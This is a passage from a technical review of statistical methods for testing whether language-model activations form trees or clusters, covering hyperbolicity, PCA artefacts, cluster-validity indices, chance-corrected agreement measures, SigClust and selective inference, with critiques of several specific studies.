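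In *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States*, a separate team, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), surveyed activations inside the network on a much larger scale. They gave ten models from the Llama and Qwen families, including one DeepSeek model built on Qwen, prompts from four benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, pronoun resolution and truthfulness. For each prompt and layer, they estimated δ from 2,000 sampled sets of four tokens and divided it by the diameter, which produced 818,904 measurements.

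The main pattern was a drop in the median between the middle and last layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers on all four benchmarks to between 0.549 and 0.676 in the last layer. Specialised training also seemed to matter. On the programming prompts, the last-layer median was 0.676 for the base model and 0.438 for a version trained on code. The team suggests that code becomes more tree-like in a model whose training made code structure central.

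However, the paper's formula cannot produce these numbers. For any distances that obey the triangle inequality, δ is at most half the diameter. For Euclidean distances, which the researchers used, the limit is 0.29 times the diameter, which the square reaches, and every median quoted above exceeds 0.29. (The Euclidean limit follows from Ptolemy's inequality, which says that the product of a quadrilateral's diagonals is never more than the sum of the products of its opposite sides.) Some conventions double δ before dividing, but that raises the Euclidean limit only to 0.59, well below 0.995. Either the published formula or the calculation must differ from what the researchers intended.

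Their comparisons between models might still reflect a real difference in whatever their code computed. The contrast between the base and code models recurred in all 50 programming prompts of a follow-up, and on generated code it remained when the researchers switched to cosine distance. They also grouped prompts by length and found that length did not explain the large differences between models. But because it is unclear what quantity their code computed, these results don't show that one model's activations are closer to a tree than another's.

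The survey also does not compare the activations with null data of matched covariance, although variance may well be concentrated differently in middle and final layers, or in base and code models. It mentions a control with random initial weights for one architecture and two benchmarks, and calls this initial evidence that the measurements depend on learned weights, but gives no figures. That control could show that training changes the score, but not that the change involves nesting, because training also changes anisotropy.

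### Principal components that split from coarse to fine

Researchers also look for hierarchy with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the items vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. If the first component separates animals from tools, and later ones separate mammals from birds and hammers from saws, the sequence resembles a tree read from the top down. This resemblance may not be good evidence that the activations form a tree.

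Four items are enough to show the problem. In the first case, they are the leaves of a balanced tree, with a similarity of 0.5 within each pair and 0.25 across pairs. In the second, they stand in a row, with a similarity of 0.5 between neighbours, 0.25 between items two steps apart and 0.125 between the ends. If the items are vectors of length 1 and similarity is their dot product, each item has a similarity of 1 with itself, and the components come from the eigenvectors of the 4 × 4 similarity matrix. An eigenvector gives each item a score, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the items' spread the component accounts for.

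| Component | Tree: eigenvalue | Tree: scores of the four items | Row: eigenvalue | Row: scores of the four items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.09 | 0.44, 0.56, 0.56, 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50, −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.63, 0.32, −0.32, −0.63 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.71, −0.71, 0, 0 | 0.54 | 0.56, −0.44, −0.44, 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.71, −0.71 | 0.38 | 0.32, −0.63, 0.63, −0.32 |

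The first component mostly reflects what all the items share, and standard principal component analysis removes that part by subtracting the mean. The first split is then the second row of the table. For both the tree and the items arranged in a row, this split puts two items on each side and has an eigenvalue of 1, so someone who looked only at it would find two groups just as readily in either arrangement.

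The later components differ. In the tree, each of the last two separates the members of one pair and ignores the other pair. In the row, the third component separates the end items from the middle ones, and the fourth alternates in sign from item to item. These divisions are finer but do not nest inside the first one, because the third component puts the two end items on the same side, while the first division put them in opposite halves.

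Even then, the scores can fail to distinguish a tree from a row. Because the tree's last two eigenvalues are equal, any rotated mixture of its last two components describes the data equally well. One such mixture has the scores 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, which have the same signs as the row's third component. The equal eigenvalues are a safer clue. With eight leaves and a similarity of 0.125 between the two halves, the balanced tree has one eigenvalue of 1.5 after the shared component, then two of 1 and four of 0.5. A row has no repeated eigenvalues. But noise separates equal eigenvalues in a finite sample, and an unbalanced tree may not have any, so a researcher would have to simulate both a plausible tree and a plausible continuum to see which resembles the activations more closely.

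The distance measures separate these two cases more directly. For vectors of length 1, the Euclidean distance is √(2 − 2s), where s is the similarity. The tree has a cophenetic correlation of exactly 1 and a δ of 0. In the row, the three distances between neighbours are tied, so the correlation depends on which items average linkage joins first. It is 0.69 if average linkage forms two pairs and 0.49 if it joins the middle two items first. The row's δ is about 5% of the diameter, rather than 0, because the items here follow a curve through several dimensions instead of a straight line.

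### Smooth data produce the same sequence

The row is a small example of a general effect. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) analysed a path in which each point equals the previous one plus independent random noise. For a long path in a space with many more dimensions than the path has steps, they proved that the scores on the k-th principal component follow a cosine wave, cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. The k-th component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or 61% for the first and 15% for the second.

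The first cosine is positive in the early half of the path and negative in the late half. The second has one sign at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle, and each later cosine divides the path into shorter stretches. An analyst would see a dominant coarse split followed by progressively finer ones, even though the steps are random and the path never branches. The researchers simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found an excellent match with the formula.

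They also studied a path that is pulled back towards the origin with a strength proportional to its distance from it. At one setting of the pull, each point is half the previous position plus fresh noise, so once the path has run for a while, the similarity between two points halves with every step between them. The four items in a row are consecutive points on such a path. The components of these paths are also waves, so the result does not depend on the path wandering off without limit.

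Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Shinn's 2023 work on phantom oscillations showed that principal component analysis finds oscillating components in signals that merely change smoothly, or that share a shape but start at slightly different times. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) explain this result and warn that very different datasets can yield similar components, which makes it hard to infer from the components how the data arose.

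Small differences in timing can turn one signal into several components. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes a case where every neuron has the same bell-shaped response, but neuron i responds slightly early or late, by a time τᵢ. To a first approximation, its activity is aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t), where z is the shared signal, z′ is its rate of change and aᵢ is the strength of the response. The second term adds a component that is positive while the signal rises and negative while it falls. This component looks like a finer distinction between early and late activity, although the population carries only one signal.

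Many properties of tokens and the things they refer to vary smoothly, including a token's position in a text, a date, a price or the size of an animal. Items that differ along such a scale would produce coarse-to-fine components even without a tree. Plotting each component's scores against the scale can help distinguish a continuum from a tree. Waves whose number of sign changes grows from one component to the next suggest a continuum. If the items form a tree, the scores should be level within each branch and change abruptly between branches.

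### A tree of emotions

The contrast between tree and continuum also matters for claims about emotions. Some psychologists arrange emotions in a hierarchy of broad and specific feelings, while others place them on continuous scales such as pleasant to unpleasant. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, report that language models form emotion trees that resemble the human hierarchy and grow more complex with model size.

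They had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions of situations, added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to each, and recorded the probabilities that a model gave to 135 emotion words as its next word. The trees therefore describe the model's output, not its internal activations. For each pair of words a and b, they multiplied the two probabilities in every prompt and added up the products, giving a number C(a, b) that is large when the model favours both words in the same situations. Writing T(a) for the sum of C(a, i) over all words i, their rule makes a a child of b if

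C(a, b)/T(a) > t and C(a, b)/T(b) < C(a, b)/T(a)

for some threshold t between 0 and 1. In their example, *optimism* becomes a child of *joy* because the model tends to favour *joy* whenever it favours *optimism*, but not the other way round.

GPT-2, the smallest model, produced no meaningful tree. Llama 3.1's trees grew more complex from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, measured by both the average and the total depth of the words. The trend held for different thresholds. Words that psychologists place in the same broad group also tended to share a parent.

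The depth of these trees is weak evidence of hierarchy, because the rule can create levels just because some words are more probable than others overall. The second condition reduces to T(a) < T(b), so the parent is always the word with the larger total. Suppose a model assigns 40% to *joy*, 30% to *sadness*, 20% to *fear* and 10% to *anger*, whatever the prompt. Then C(a, b)/T(a) is the probability of b. With a threshold of 0.15, the rule places *joy* above *sadness*, *sadness* above *fear* and *fear* above *anger*, which makes four levels. If the model instead gave all the words the same probability, the rule would return no links.

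Differences in depth between GPT-2 and the Llama models could therefore partly reflect how unevenly the models use emotion words. Comparing models of different sizes does not rule this out. A suitable null would shuffle each word's probabilities across the prompts, separately for each word, so that any remaining depth came from word popularity.

The agreement with human groups is harder to explain by popularity, which wouldn't lead the rule to put *optimism* under *joy* instead of under an equally common word for sadness. The groups contain 16 words for love, 33 for joy, 3 for surprise, 29 for anger, 37 for sadness and 17 for fear. If words were linked at random, about 21% of the links would be between words in the same group.

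But a model that encoded only whether a feeling is pleasant would do better than that. Random links among the words for love and joy connect two words from the same group 55% of the time, and random links among the words for anger, sadness and fear do so 35% of the time. The tree's links would have to exceed these rates to favour a hierarchy of emotions over a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant.

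## Cluster-validity indices and what their values mean

A partition is a simpler claim than a tree because it has no nesting. Researchers usually support it with a validity index, a number meant to measure how good the clusters are. An internal index uses only the data and the partition, and gives evidence about whether the algorithm divided a single cloud of points. An external index compares the partition with another, such as one based on human categories.

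Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, tested 26 internal indices on more than 16,000 artificial datasets. Most of the traditional ones compare how compact the clusters are with how far apart they are, and work best when clusters are roughly ball-shaped. Density-based indices instead check whether clusters are dense regions surrounded by sparse space.

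### The silhouette and the Calinski–Harabasz index

The silhouette gives each item a score. Let a be the item's mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and, as *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) sets out, the index is the average of s over all items. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that an item is closer on average to another cluster than to its own. For the four points at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3, divided into the two pairs that average linkage found, the scores are as follows.

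| Item | a | b | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | 1 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| B (1) | 1 | 1.7 | 0.41 |
| C (2.1) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| D (3.3) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.57 |

The average is 0.47. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.25 indicate weak structure, above 0.5 reasonable structure and above 0.7 strong structure, so these nearly evenly spaced points come close to "reasonable".

The Calinski–Harabasz index uses sums of squares. W is the sum of squared distances from the items to their cluster means. B is the sum of squared distances from the cluster means to the overall mean, with each cluster counted once per member. For n items in k clusters,

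CH = [B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)]

The two pairs have B = 4.84 and W = 1.22, so CH is 7.9. Unlike the silhouette, CH has no upper limit, and it grows with the number of items. Duplicating each of the four points raises it to 23.8, although the pairs are no further apart. CH values from 200,000 tokens therefore can't be compared with values from 1,000.

### Why the best index always names a number

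Researchers often run a clustering algorithm for several values of k and keep the partition with the best index. They can't choose k by minimising W, because W tends to fall as k rises, as Tibshirani and Walther (2005) note. Some look for an "elbow", a value of k after which W falls much more slowly, but Tibshirani and Walther call this rule statistical folklore. With the silhouette and CH, researchers choose the k that gives the highest value, but some k will give the highest value even if the data have no clusters.

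Suppose 1,000 animal names are evenly spaced along a line from small animals to large ones. K-means cuts the line into k equal stretches, and we can calculate both indices from their formulas.

| Number of clusters | Silhouette | Calinski–Harabasz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | 0.63 | 2,994 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 3,988 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 5,970 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 10,890 |

The silhouette is highest at two clusters, with a score that counts as reasonable under the rule of thumb. CH is highest at ten only because that is the largest number tried, and it would keep rising until k is about 500. The correct answer is one cluster, shown in the first row, where neither index has a value. With only one cluster there is no nearest other cluster, so b doesn't exist, and CH becomes zero divided by zero. *Pooled variable scaling for cluster analysis* (2019) rejects many popular indices because they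 give no reasonable way to compare one cluster with several.

Even when clusters exist, the best index may not identify the best partition. Simpson and colleagues show a dataset with four true clusters for which k-means gave a better result with three clusters than with four. In another dataset, the silhouette and the older Dunn index both ranked the true partition first. If the algorithm had not produced that partition, the one ranked highest by the silhouette would have scored almost 0.9 on an external index of agreement with the truth, while the one ranked highest by the Dunn index would have scored below 0.6.

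### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed an index that can return one cluster. The gap statistic compares W with the value it would have in data without clusters. The researcher generates B artificial datasets from a uniform distribution, in which every position within some region is equally likely, and clusters each of them in the same way as the real data. Then

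Gap(k) = mean of log W*(k) − log W(k)

where W* comes from the artificial data. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, give the selection rule, which takes the smallest k for which

Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k + 1) − s(k + 1)

Here s is the standard deviation of log W* over the artificial datasets, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B). For the evenly spread animal names, W and W* are about equal at every k, so the gap stays near zero and the rule selects k = 1.

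The answer depends on the region that the uniform distribution covers. *Uncovering the formation of ultra-compact dwarf galaxies by multivariate statistical analysis* (2012) describes the two usual choices. One is to sample each dimension separately over its observed range, and the other is to sample from a box aligned with the data's principal components.

When dimensions are correlated, this choice can decide the result. Suppose the items lie evenly along the diagonal of a square. Cutting the diagonal in half reduces W to a quarter of its value. Under the first choice, the artificial data fill the square, and the best cut reduces their W only to 62.5%. The gap therefore rises by log(0.625/0.25), or 0.92, and keeps rising with each further cut, so the rule never returns one cluster. Under the second choice, the box shrinks to the diagonal, and the rule correctly returns one cluster. But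 smooth data often trace curves through activation space, and a box can't follow a curve, so the rule may report clusters in a continuum even under the second choice.

The gap statistic can also fail on data that does contain clusters. Mohajer and colleagues simulated 1,530 points in two clusters whose centres were five standard deviations apart. The statistic's rule for choosing the number of clusters, k, found both as long as the larger had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. With 1,360 points in one and 170 in the other, it returned a single cluster. In another simulation, with two clusters in 100 dimensions, the average gap rose at every k, so the rule had no stopping point. The rule worked on a two-dimensional version of the same data.

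Small changes to the statistic's definition can also change the number of clusters it gives. On a standard set of measurements of three iris species, the original statistic gives three clusters. A version that weights clusters differently gives two, and that version without the logarithm gives seven.

A positive gap is evidence that the items are not spread evenly through a box. Activations could be uneven for many reasons, so a single bell-shaped cloud is usually a more relevant null hypothesis than a uniform box. A formal test based on the 2-means cluster index uses such a cloud as its null hypothesis.

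### What activations do to the scores

The number of dimensions alone can push a silhouette towards zero. In *A Graph-based Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters*, Bai and Chu (2024) simulated three groups of 100 points and kept the distance between neighbouring centres at about 4.5 as they added dimensions. With 50 or more dimensions, the distances within and between groups had almost the same distribution, but clustering into three still recovered more than 95% of the memberships. In 500 dimensions, a typical distance is 31.6 within a group and 31.9 between neighbouring groups, so the silhouette of the true partition is about 0.01, compared with roughly 0.6 in two dimensions.

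Anisotropy, by contrast, can raise the silhouette of data that has no clusters. When a single Gaussian cloud in 2,048 dimensions is cut in half through the middle, the two halves have a silhouette close to zero if the variance is equal in all directions. If one direction holds half of the variance and the cut runs across it, the silhouette is about 0.25, some 25 times as high as for Bai and Chu's three real groups in 500 dimensions. A fixed threshold such as 0.25 or 0.5 therefore can't separate real clusters from artefacts in activation data. Like δ, a silhouette needs to be compared with values from matched simulated data.

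A few very large dimensions can make an index's value depend on the choice of distance. For example, a set of activation vectors might have one coordinate that is 80 for half of the items and 120 for the rest, while the remaining coordinates form vectors of length 10 that point in unrelated directions. The Euclidean distance is 14.1 within a group and 42.4 between groups, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Cosine distance ignores length, and all these vectors point mostly along the large coordinate, so the same partition has a silhouette of only 0.05. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation would also remove most of the separation, because the large coordinate would then count no more than any other. None of these versions is wrong, but if a researcher reports only one, readers can't tell whether the clusters reflect more than a single coordinate.

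Token frequency affects the average silhouette. Suppose one cluster contains 900 occurrences of common words with a silhouette of 0.6, and ten clusters of rarer words contain 10 occurrences each with a silhouette of 0. The overall average is 0.54, even though ten of the eleven clusters have no separation. *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* also describes a version that averages within each cluster first and then over clusters, which gives 0.05 here. Many occurrences of the same word may also form a tight cluster that reflects only the word's identity. Dalvi and colleagues removed very common words before clustering BERT's activations, which reduces both effects.

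Some algorithms, including density-based ones like the one Katzy and colleagues used on attention patterns, can label items as noise and leave them unclustered. Scoring only the remaining items favours partitions that discard items that are hard to cluster. Simpson and colleagues multiply the index by the share of items assigned to clusters, so a silhouette of 0.6 with 40% of the items discarded becomes 0.36.

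The largest distortion may come from calculating an index from a plot of the data. UMAP and t-SNE draw high-dimensional data in two dimensions, mainly by keeping each item near its closest neighbours. They do not preserve longer distances, and they can turn slight differences in density into widely separated groups. A silhouette calculated from the plot's coordinates therefore includes any separation that the method added. Calculating it from the original activations avoids this. If the analysis needs the low-dimensional version, the researcher can run the same reduction on simulated data without clusters and see how high those data score.

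### Comparing two partitions

External indices don't use distances, but they need a correction for chance. The Rand index is the fraction of item pairs that are together in both partitions or separated in both. Suppose one partition splits six items, a to f, into abc and def, and another splits them into abd and cef. Of the 15 pairs, two (ab and ef) are together in both partitions and five are separated in both, so the Rand index is 7/15, or 0.47.

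This looks like partial agreement, but random partitions would do better. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts only the pairs that both partitions join, and subtracts the number expected if the items were shuffled among clusters of the same sizes:

ARI = (joined in both − expected) / (maximum − expected)

Each partition joins six pairs, so the overlap expected by chance is 6 × 6/15 = 2.4. The maximum overlap is the average number of pairs the two partitions join, here 6. The ARI is therefore (2 − 2.4)/(6 − 2.4), or −0.11. Identical partitions score 1, random ones average 0, and a negative score means less agreement than expected by chance.

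Adjusted mutual information (AMI) applies the same correction to mutual information, the number of bits that an item's cluster in one partition provides about its cluster in the other. For the six items, the mutual information is 0.08 bits, and specifying an item's cluster in either partition takes 1 bit. Normalized mutual information (NMI) is the ratio of these two values, here 0.08. Shuffled partitions share 0.17 bits on average, so the AMI is (0.08 − 0.17)/(1 − 0.17), again −0.11.

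| Measure | abc, def against abd, cef | Average for shuffled items |
|---|---|---|
| Rand index | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| NMI | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy after matching | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| ARI | −0.11 | 0 |
| AMI | −0.11 | 0 |

Correcting for chance matters most when there are many clusters and few items in each. If 48 words belong to eight categories of six, random clusters of the same sizes have an average NMI of 0.30 with those categories, so an uncorrected score of 0.30 in such a study would be no better than chance.

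A high ARI or AMI doesn't show that the clusters are separate. If a researcher labels the evenly spread animals "small" or "large" according to which half of the line they occupy, k-means with two clusters will reproduce the labels almost perfectly, even though no gap separates the two groups. Simpson and colleagues caution that class labels need not correspond to clusters in the data, so a low score doesn't rule out real clusters that differ from the labels.

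### Accuracy after matching clusters to labels

Some studies report accuracy instead because it is easier to understand. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the researcher assigns each cluster a label, usually the most common one among its members, and counts the items whose label matches. With two equally common labels, accuracy can never fall below 50% under this procedure. If one assignment of labels to two clusters matched only 45% of the items, the researcher would swap the labels and report 55%. Chance deviations from 50% in either direction therefore raise the reported accuracy.

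For two clusters of equal size and n items, the expected accuracy with random labels is about

0.5 + 0.4/√n

which is 0.54 for 100 items and 0.51 for 1,000. In the example with six items, every possible split into threes matches at least four items, so 67% is the lowest accuracy that can occur.

In *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, Salvi and Wolfson (2026) illustrate the problem with recordings of how a processor throttled its speed while two Llama models processed emotional and neutral prompts. They used k-means to divide the recordings into two clusters. They state that chance accuracy is exactly 0.50, but their test with random labels gave averages between 0.528 and 0.536. Of the features they clustered, the slope of the throttling over time gave the highest accuracy for the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.609, and it gave 0.544 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both accuracies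 exceed 0.50, but Salvi and Wolfson conclude that the smaller model's result is indistinguishable from chance when compared with the random labels.

The random-label test is imperfect. It used 160 recordings at a time, while the real comparison used 320, for which the formula gives a chance level of 0.522. More importantly, the 320 recordings came from only 40 prompts, each repeated eight times. If repeats of a prompt tend to fall in the same cluster, the effective number of items is closer to 40, and chance could be as high as 0.56. A fairer null would shuffle the labels of whole prompts, and the larger model's result might look much less impressive against it.

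The study is weak evidence for its larger claim. It did not measure activations, and its emotional prompts also differ from the neutral ones in vocabulary, grammatical person and tense. Salvi and Wolfson acknowledge that these differences could affect the processor, so even a clear separation would not show that emotion was the cause, let alone consciousness. The lesson about chance levels does not depend on what the recordings mean.

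### Language-model clusters and human categories

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, used AMI to compare language models' clusters with human categories. They assembled 1,049 items from three 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how well items such as *chair* fit categories such as *furniture*. For each of more than 40 models, they clustered the items' vectors by k-means, using as many clusters as there were human categories.

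The mean AMI was about 0.45 for the models' token embeddings, and about 0.55 when Shani and colleagues chose the best layer of each model. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models 100 times its size. Chance agreement scores 0, so these values would indicate substantial agreement. Choosing the best of many layers inflates the 0.55 somewhat, because the highest of several chance scores is usually above 0, but probably not by enough to account for all of it.

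The detailed results do not match these averages. An appendix lists scores computed from the token embeddings for more than 30 models on each of the three datasets, and no AMI value exceeds 0.29. BERT-large scores 0.20, 0.27 and 0.16, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scores 0.03 or less on all three. Even with the few models missing from the list, the mean could not reach 0.45. The table also contains negative NMI values, which are impossible because mutual information is never below zero. Until the discrepancy is resolved, the safest conclusion is that most of the models agree with human categories more than chance would predict, by an uncertain amount.

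Another of their results helps rule out the clustering procedure as the source of the agreement. In OLMo-7B, which has public checkpoints, AMI rose from near zero after 1,000 training steps to about 0.45 after 100,000. The items, human categories and method stayed the same, so the increase must come from training.

Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words it appears with, scored about as well as the best layers of modern models. So the models' agreement with human categories could reflect only which words occur in similar contexts, rather than a more elaborate organisation of concepts. The agreement is also little evidence that the clusters are well separated. Shani and colleagues fixed the number of clusters in advance to match the human categories, and AMI would be just as high if the boundaries ran through a continuous cloud of points.

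## Testing a split against a single-cluster null

To show that a split separates real clusters rather than dividing one continuous cloud, a researcher has to compare it with the splits that clustering would produce in data from a single cluster. Standard tests for a difference between two groups can't do this, because they assume that someone defined the groups before seeing the data.

### Double use of the data

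Draw 100 numbers from one Gaussian with variance 1, and call those below the median "low" and the rest "high". The high half averages about 0.80 and the low half about −0.80, while the standard deviation within each half is only 0.60. The usual t statistic, the difference in means divided by its standard error, is

t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

A t of about 2 is normally enough for significance at the 0.05 level, and a t of 13 corresponds to a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. But there is only one group, and the cut guaranteed the difference that the test detected. Statisticians call this double use of the data, or double dipping, because the same data are used first to define the groups and then as evidence for them.

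Clustering algorithms do the same in many dimensions. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) used Ward's hierarchical clustering to divide 600 memory T cells into three clusters by gene activity. As far as anyone knows, the cells are all one type, but an ordinary test for a difference in means gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for all three pairs of clusters.

The usual way of holding back part of the data does not solve this problem. A researcher clusters half of the items, assigns each item in the other half to the nearest cluster, and runs the test on that second half. The assignment still depends on where the second-half items lie, so it again creates the difference being tested. Gao and colleagues found that this procedure also produced far too many small p-values in 2,000 simulated datasets without clusters.

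### SigClust

SigClust, which Yufeng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids the problem by simulating data and then splitting the simulated data too. Its null hypothesis is that all items come from one Gaussian distribution. Its test statistic is the 2-means cluster index, the share of the total sum of squares that remains within clusters after k-means splits the items into two clusters. In the notation of the Calinski–Harabasz index, this is W/(W + B), so smaller values mean tighter clusters. The four points at 0, 1, 2.1 and 3.3 have an index of 1.22/6.06, or 0.20.

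Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, set out the procedure:

1. Calculate the index for the real data.
2. Estimate the variance along each principal direction of the data (the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix).
3. Simulate many datasets of the same size from a Gaussian with those variances.
4. Run k-means on each simulated dataset and calculate its index.
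5. Find the share of simulated indices that are as small as the real one.

Shifting or rotating the data leaves the index unchanged, so the researcher needs only the variances, not the directions. In 2,048 dimensions, that means 2,048 numbers instead of about 2.1 million.

The variances matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues prove that for one Gaussian in a very large sample, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d, the index is

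1 − (2/π) × λ₁ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The best cut runs across the longest direction and removes 2/π, or 64%, of the variance in that direction and none of the rest. With equal variances in 2,048 dimensions, the index is 0.9997. If the leading direction holds half of the variance, the index falls to 1 − 0.5 × 2/π, or about 0.68, even though the data still form a single cluster. A researcher who compared that 0.68 with simulations from an isotropic Gaussian (one with equal variance in every direction) would get the smallest possible p-value and report two clusters that do not exist. SigClust avoids this error if its variance estimates are accurate.

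The variances of the null Gaussian are hard to estimate when there are fewer items than dimensions. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 items from one Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The original SigClust raised every variance below an estimated noise level up to that level. With only 100 items, about 900 of the sample variances are zero, and raising each of them to 1 increases the total from about 2,000 to 2,900. The leading direction's share drops from a half to about a third, and the expected cluster index under the null rises from 0.68 to 0.78. The simulated data's index then looks too low for a single cluster, and the test rejected the true null hypothesis in all 100 repetitions.

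Their revised version also calculates a second set of variances, with the large ones reduced, and uses whichever set gives the smaller index in each simulation. It rejected the null once in the same 100 repetitions. The danger is greatest for studies that average activations into one vector per concept and have fewer concepts than dimensions, such as 900 concepts in 4,096 dimensions. Studies with many more tokens than dimensions can estimate the variances much better, if the tokens are independent.

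A division can be useful even when its p-value is large. Huang and colleagues tested two subtypes of breast cancer, luminal A and luminal B, which doctors distinguish for good clinical reasons. The p-value was 1 because the two subtypes are essentially the two ends of one stretched Gaussian cloud, like the small and large animals.

### Testing each node of a dendrogram

Kimes and colleagues extended SigClust to test the splits in a tree one at a time. In their example, Ward linkage arranged 150 two-dimensional points into a tree, and the second merge from the top joined groups of 43 and 53 points. They fitted a Gaussian to those 96 points alone, simulated 1,000 datasets of 96 points from it, built a Ward tree from each and cut it into two. They then compared the real split with the simulated ones. The p-value was 0.020 for the height of the merge and 0 for the 2-means index, which the correction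 of Phipson and Smyth raises to about 0.001.

The procedure starts at the root and works downwards. It tests a node only if it has already rejected the null hypothesis at the node above. For a node with N_j of the N items, the p-value has to fall below

α(N_j − 1)/(N − 1)

where α is the overall false alarm rate, usually 0.05. The cutoff is 0.05 at the root of the 150-point tree and 0.05 × 95/149, or 0.032, at the node with 96 points, so both p-values pass. These cutoffs keep the chance of even one false split anywhere in the tree at or below α, provided the Gaussian null is correctly estimated.

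Testing down from the root, and stopping where the null is not rejected, also prevents false splits within a single cluster. Half of a Gaussian cloud is not Gaussian, because it ends abruptly at the cut. If testing continued below a node that is a single cloud, it could correctly reject the Gaussian null for each half and wrongly report clusters inside the cloud.

Kimes and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that applies the original SigClust at every node. They simulated clusters of 50 items in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, and counted how often each method found the right number of clusters in 100 datasets.

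| True clusters | Distance between neighbours | Original SigClust at each node | New test, merge height | New test, 2-means index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three in a row | 8 | 0 | 5 | 66 |
| Three in a row | 12 | 16 | 93 | 100 |
| Three in a row | 20 | 70 | 79 | 99 |
| Four, all equally far apart | 8 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Four, all equally far apart | 10 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

The version with the 2-means index did best throughout. It can find groups that a silhouette would barely detect, since the silhouette at a distance of 8 is only about 0.02. With single Gaussian clouds of 50 or 100 items, the new test raised almost no false alarms, fewer than the 5 in 100 that the threshold allows. The test is this conservative because variances are hard to estimate, and being conservative somewhat reduces its power, the probability of detecting real clusters.

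The shrinking cutoff may also make the lower branches of a large tree fail the test simply because they are small. Among 337 breast tumours of five known subtypes, the method found three clusters and then stopped at a node with a p-value of 0.029, because the cutoff there was 0.018.

The resampling test of Bongiorno and colleagues compares the height of each merge with that of the merge above it, so it suits a claim about nesting better than the Gaussian null does. But it treats each column of the data as an independent measurement, and the dimensions of an activation matrix are usually correlated.

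### Conditioning on the clusters

Gao and colleagues use another method, called selective inference. They still test whether two clusters have different means, but they compare the observed difference only with differences from datasets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters.

To make this calculable, they consider a single line of alternative datasets. Imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line between their means, while everything else about the data stays fixed. Let S be the set of distances at which the algorithm still returns these two clusters. If D is the distance between the means of two groups fixed in advance, when their true means are equal, the p-value is

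p = P(D ≥ observed distance, given that D is in S)

For the 100 draws split at their median, the observed distance is 1.60, and a typical gap between neighbouring values near the median is 0.025. If the halves are moved together by more than that gap, they overlap and a median split no longer produces the same groups, so S contains every distance above 1.575. For groups fixed in advance, D has a standard error of 0.2. It is extremely unlikely to exceed either 1.575 or 1.60, but it is about 37% as likely to exceed 1.60 as to exceed 1.575. The p-value is therefore 0.37 instead of 10⁻²⁰. With the same means and a gap of 0.25, p would have been below 0.0001, so the evidence in this example comes from the empty space between the groups and not from the distance between their means.

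When two clusters have equal true means, p falls below 0.05 in exactly 5% of the datasets that yield those clusters. This holds for any sample size, but it assumes independent items, Gaussian noise and a known noise variance. Gao and colleagues estimate the variance, and they show that overestimating it still keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% in large samples. When they split memory T cells into three clusters, the p-values for the three pairs were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When they mixed in two other cell types, the three clusters matched the types almost exactly, and every p-value was below 10⁻²⁷.

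The method loses power to detect real differences between clusters. In data on the bills and flippers of 107 penguins, it gave p = 0.59 for two clusters of the same species, where an ordinary test gave 0.004. But it also gave 0.07, 0.29 and 0.71 for three pairs of clusters from different species that look clearly separate in a plot. In those cases, moving the two clusters slightly closer together would have changed the clustering, so the observed distance was close to the edge of S and could hardly count as unusual.

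*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) provides the same kind of p-value for k-means. Testing which neurons differ between two clusters also uses the data twice, once to find the clusters and again to test each neuron. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) develops a test for this case.

### Randomized merges

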